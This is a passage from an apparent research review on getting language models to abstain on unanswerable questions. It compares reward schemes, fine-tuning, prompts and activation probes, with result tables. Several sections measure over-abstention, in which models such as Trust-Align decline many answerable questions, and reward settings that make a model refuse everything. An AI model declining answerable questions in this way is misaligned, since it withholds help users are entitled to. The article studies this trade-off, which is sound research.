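To discourage abstaining for the wrong reason, Liang and colleagues gave Abstain-R1 only 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question. It received another 0.7 if a small verifier model judged that its explanation matched a reference explanation. It lost a point for answering "I don't know" to an answerable question.

This makes abstaining riskier for a model that can't explain what is wrong with the question. If the model always explains the defect correctly, the threshold for abstaining is the same as in Judge-Then-Solve. A model that never explains it correctly should abstain only if u > (1 + p)/(1.3 + p), so it needs to be at least 77% sure that the question has no answer.

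The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in percent.

| Version | Abstained when unanswerable | Abstained and explained correctly | Abstained when answerable | Correct when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 44.4 | 23.2 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 53.3 |
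| Both, no reward for explaining | 64.5 | 50.2 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Both, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |

The reward for explanations had a modest effect, adding about 5 points to the share of correct explanations and nearly 4 to abstention, but over-abstention also rose by about 3. Most of the ability to explain came from the fine-tuning examples, because the version without them rarely explained an abstention correctly. Yet that version best separated answerable and unanswerable questions, with a difference of nearly 53 points compared with 48 for Abstain-R1. Knowing when to abstain and explaining why therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

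Removing the penalty for needless abstention raised recall by 14 points and over-abstention by 16, which is a poor exchange for most uses.

The large gains also come from a test that draws on the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark that Liang and colleagues did not use for training, recall rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%, and over-abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

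### Rewards for admitting ignorance

Two other studies reward "I don't know" on questions that all have answers, so they address what a model doesn't know or can't solve, not missing premises. But they show how sensitive a model can be to small changes in the reward.

Jha and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed value r for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" if the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option.

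| Value of "I don't know" | Accuracy at which answering pays | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

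Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it answered, and it began to abstain on most questions once the threshold reached 50%. Qwen was right on about 71% and kept answering at every setting. These results fit Bottman and Oblomkov's finding that a penalty can make a model abstain on every question once the threshold passes its average accuracy.

At r = 0.3, Qwen abstained more often, which lowered its correct and wrong answers by about 17 points each. Abstaining on the same number of extra questions at random would have lowered correct answers by about 24 points and wrong ones by only 10, so Qwen was somewhat better than chance at choosing which questions to skip. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are meaningless.

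Counting only the errors avoided can be misleading, as Granite's results on competition-style mathematics show. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know", then applied reinforcement learning. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but the model answered only 35% of the problems correctly. With reinforcement learning alone, it never abstained and answered 66% correctly and 34% wrongly.

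*KARL* rewards "I don't know" only on questions the model seems unable to answer. For each question, the model writes a group of responses. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group attempt an answer. The eighth earns more on average by abstaining if (1 − p)⁷ > p, which holds when the model is right less than about one time in five. This allows much more guessing than a fixed reward with r = 0, where the threshold is 50%. However, if the other seven all abstain, none of them can be correct, so an eighth abstention is certain to earn 1 and answering earns less on average unless the model is always right. This reward could therefore also push a model towards abstaining.

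To guard against that, *KARL* uses an ordinary binary reward for half of the questions in the first stage and the new reward for all of them in the second. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, in percent.

| Reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Binary | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Fixed, with r = 0 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
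| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

The paper's figure of 38.6% for the fall in wrong answers is in percentage points, and the relative fall is about 70%. KARL also gave more correct answers than the original model. The binary reward produced nearly 14 points more correct answers than KARL, but also 27 points more wrong ones, so many users would still prefer KARL.

When the first stage used the binary reward for every question, Llama stopped abstaining completely. The second stage never brought abstention back because the model no longer sampled any abstentions to reinforce. This result is directly relevant to reasoning models that already guess at everything. Fine-tuning on examples of abstention, as Gu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues did, is one way to get a model to produce some abstentions that can then be reinforced.

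KARL's reward could in principle also work for problems with missing premises. If a problem has no answer, no response can match an answer key, so abstaining would always earn 1. But abstaining would also earn 1 on any sound problem that is too hard for the model. The experiments included no ill-posed problems.

### Changing the prompt or the trace

Gu and colleagues' prompt raised abstention exactly as much as plain training did for the DeepSeek model, and slightly more for Qwen. It lowered both models' accuracy on the sound questions by a few points, possibly because it also included an instruction to use as few tokens as possible. Judge-Then-Solve adds format instructions to the system prompt, so a fairer comparison would also give the plainly trained models a prompt of this kind.

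Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that a carefully written system prompt raised abstention on AbstentionBench, though they argue that it doesn't fix how models reason about uncertainty. Prompts also work better for some models than others. In Liang and colleagues' tests, five worked examples raised abstention by 50 points in Qwen2.5 3B and 9 points in the 32B model, but lowered it by 1 point in the 7B model. Even in the 7B model, the examples raised the rate of correct explanations of what was wrong with the problem from 2.3% to 36.7%.

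Liu and colleagues use the probes described earlier to intervene while the model is reasoning. When a probe indicates that the question is probably unanswerable, a program inserts an instruction to make no assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if necessary information is missing, then ends the reasoning early. The table shows the effect on SUM, in percent.

| Model | Abstained when unanswerable | Correct when answerable |
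|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 → 74.3 | 70.4 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

These gains are large given that the models' weights did not change, and the models gave a correct reason for 84 to 88% of their abstentions. The original prompt already allowed "I don't know", so permission to abstain can't alone explain the improvement.

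The instruction helped more than the early stop. When Liu and colleagues cut the reasoning short without inserting the instruction, fewer traces ran out of tokens, but invented answers became more common in all three models they tested, possibly because a model that has to stop early guesses sooner. In Qwen3-8B, invented answers rose from 16.6% to 30.3%.

When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the method on a wider range of questions, it made Qwen3-4B-Thinking decline a third of the answerable ones, and abstention on the unanswerable ones stayed at 79%. Their own SURE version of the model abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions and 18% of the answerable ones. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, so users of closed models can't apply it themselves.

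Trace inversion begins after the trace is finished. A model reads only the trace and reconstructs the question it seems to answer. A mismatch with the user's question is a reason to abstain. For R1's trace about Kyle's book, the reconstructed question would probably mention a 25% discount. The mismatch might be harder to detect when the trace repeats the original question many times, as that one does.

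### Better judgement or just more caution?

A method can make a model abstain more often by helping it recognise unanswerable questions or by making it abstain on weaker evidence. *DeclineCraft* offers the most independent test of this, because it evaluates other teams' models on questions those teams had not prepared for. The questions are about the video game Minecraft, and the unanswerable ones ask about later additions to the game, such as copper horse armour.

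With one document search, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a version of it that another team had fine-tuned to abstain, did so on 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The search found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing passages can explain only a small share of the ones it didn't attempt.

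Trust-Align's recall minus its over-abstention is about 33 points. The original model's difference would have been 35.7 if it had attempted every answerable question, so the fine-tuning may not have improved it. Abstain-R1 and a larger Trust-Align model also abstained more on both answerable and unanswerable questions. *DeclineCraft* concludes that all three models only moved along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering.

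Some models without this special training did much better. Qwen3 4B, with reasoning on, correctly abstained on 62.9% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 98.4% of the answerable ones, so it attempted answerable questions 61 points more often than unanswerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off, abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, close to Trust-Align's rate, and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

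Results on questions about recent facts are only indirect evidence of how models handle problems with missing premises. *DeclineCraft* changed the prompt template for Abstain-R1 and didn't test Judge-Then-Solve, SURE or the probe method.

On their own test sets, several of those methods substantially raised the difference between recall and over-abstention. That makes a model more useful, but it doesn't prove that the model recognises defects better. A model may have a good internal estimate of whether a question has an answer and still abstain only when it is almost certain there is none. Abstaining on weaker evidence would then catch many more defective questions while declining only a few more answerable ones, with no improvement in the estimate. To tell better recognition from a lower threshold for abstaining, researchers would have to adjust each method until it declined the same share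 of answerable questions, then compare abstention recall.

The last table lists the main results, in percent unless otherwise noted. The gains can't be compared across tests because the questions, prompts and scoring all differ. Every question in the KARL and MedMCQA rows has an answer, so the gain in those rows is the drop in wrong answers.

| Method | Model | Gain | Cost on answerable questions | Test |
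|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking prompt | R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Abstention 18.6 → 52.7 | Answered 100 → 99.6 | Missing premises and part of AbstentionBench |
| Checking prompt | Qwen3 30B Thinking | Abstention 21.1 → 65.8 | Answered 100 → 98.8 | Same |
| Plain training | R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Abstention 18.6 → 52.7 | Answered 100 → 99.4 | Same |
| Judge-Then-Solve | R1 Distill Qwen 14B | Abstention 18.6 → 88.5 | Answered 100 → 92.4 | Same |
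| Judge-Then-Solve | Qwen3 30B Thinking | Abstention 21.1 → 72.4 | Answered 100 → 94.7 | Same |
| SURE | Four models, 4B to 8B | Abstention up by about 15 to 18 points | Accuracy down by 3 points | AbstentionBench and grade-school math |
| Abstain-R1 | Qwen2.5 3B | Abstention 9.4 → 68.1 | Needless abstention 18.8 → 20.4 | Abstain-Test |
| Probe and instruction | R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Abstention 21.1 → 73.9 | Accuracy 69.7 → 67.3 | SUM |
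| Trust-Align | Qwen2.5 3B | Abstention 35.7 → 89.3 | Only 43.6 attempted afterwards | DeclineCraft |
| KARL | Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers 55.3 → 16.7 | Correct answers 42.7, against 56.3 with a binary reward | NaturalQuestions |
| Fixed reward, r = 0.3 | Qwen3 4B | Wrong answers 27.3 → 10.3 | Correct answers 65.4 → 48.0 | MedMCQA |
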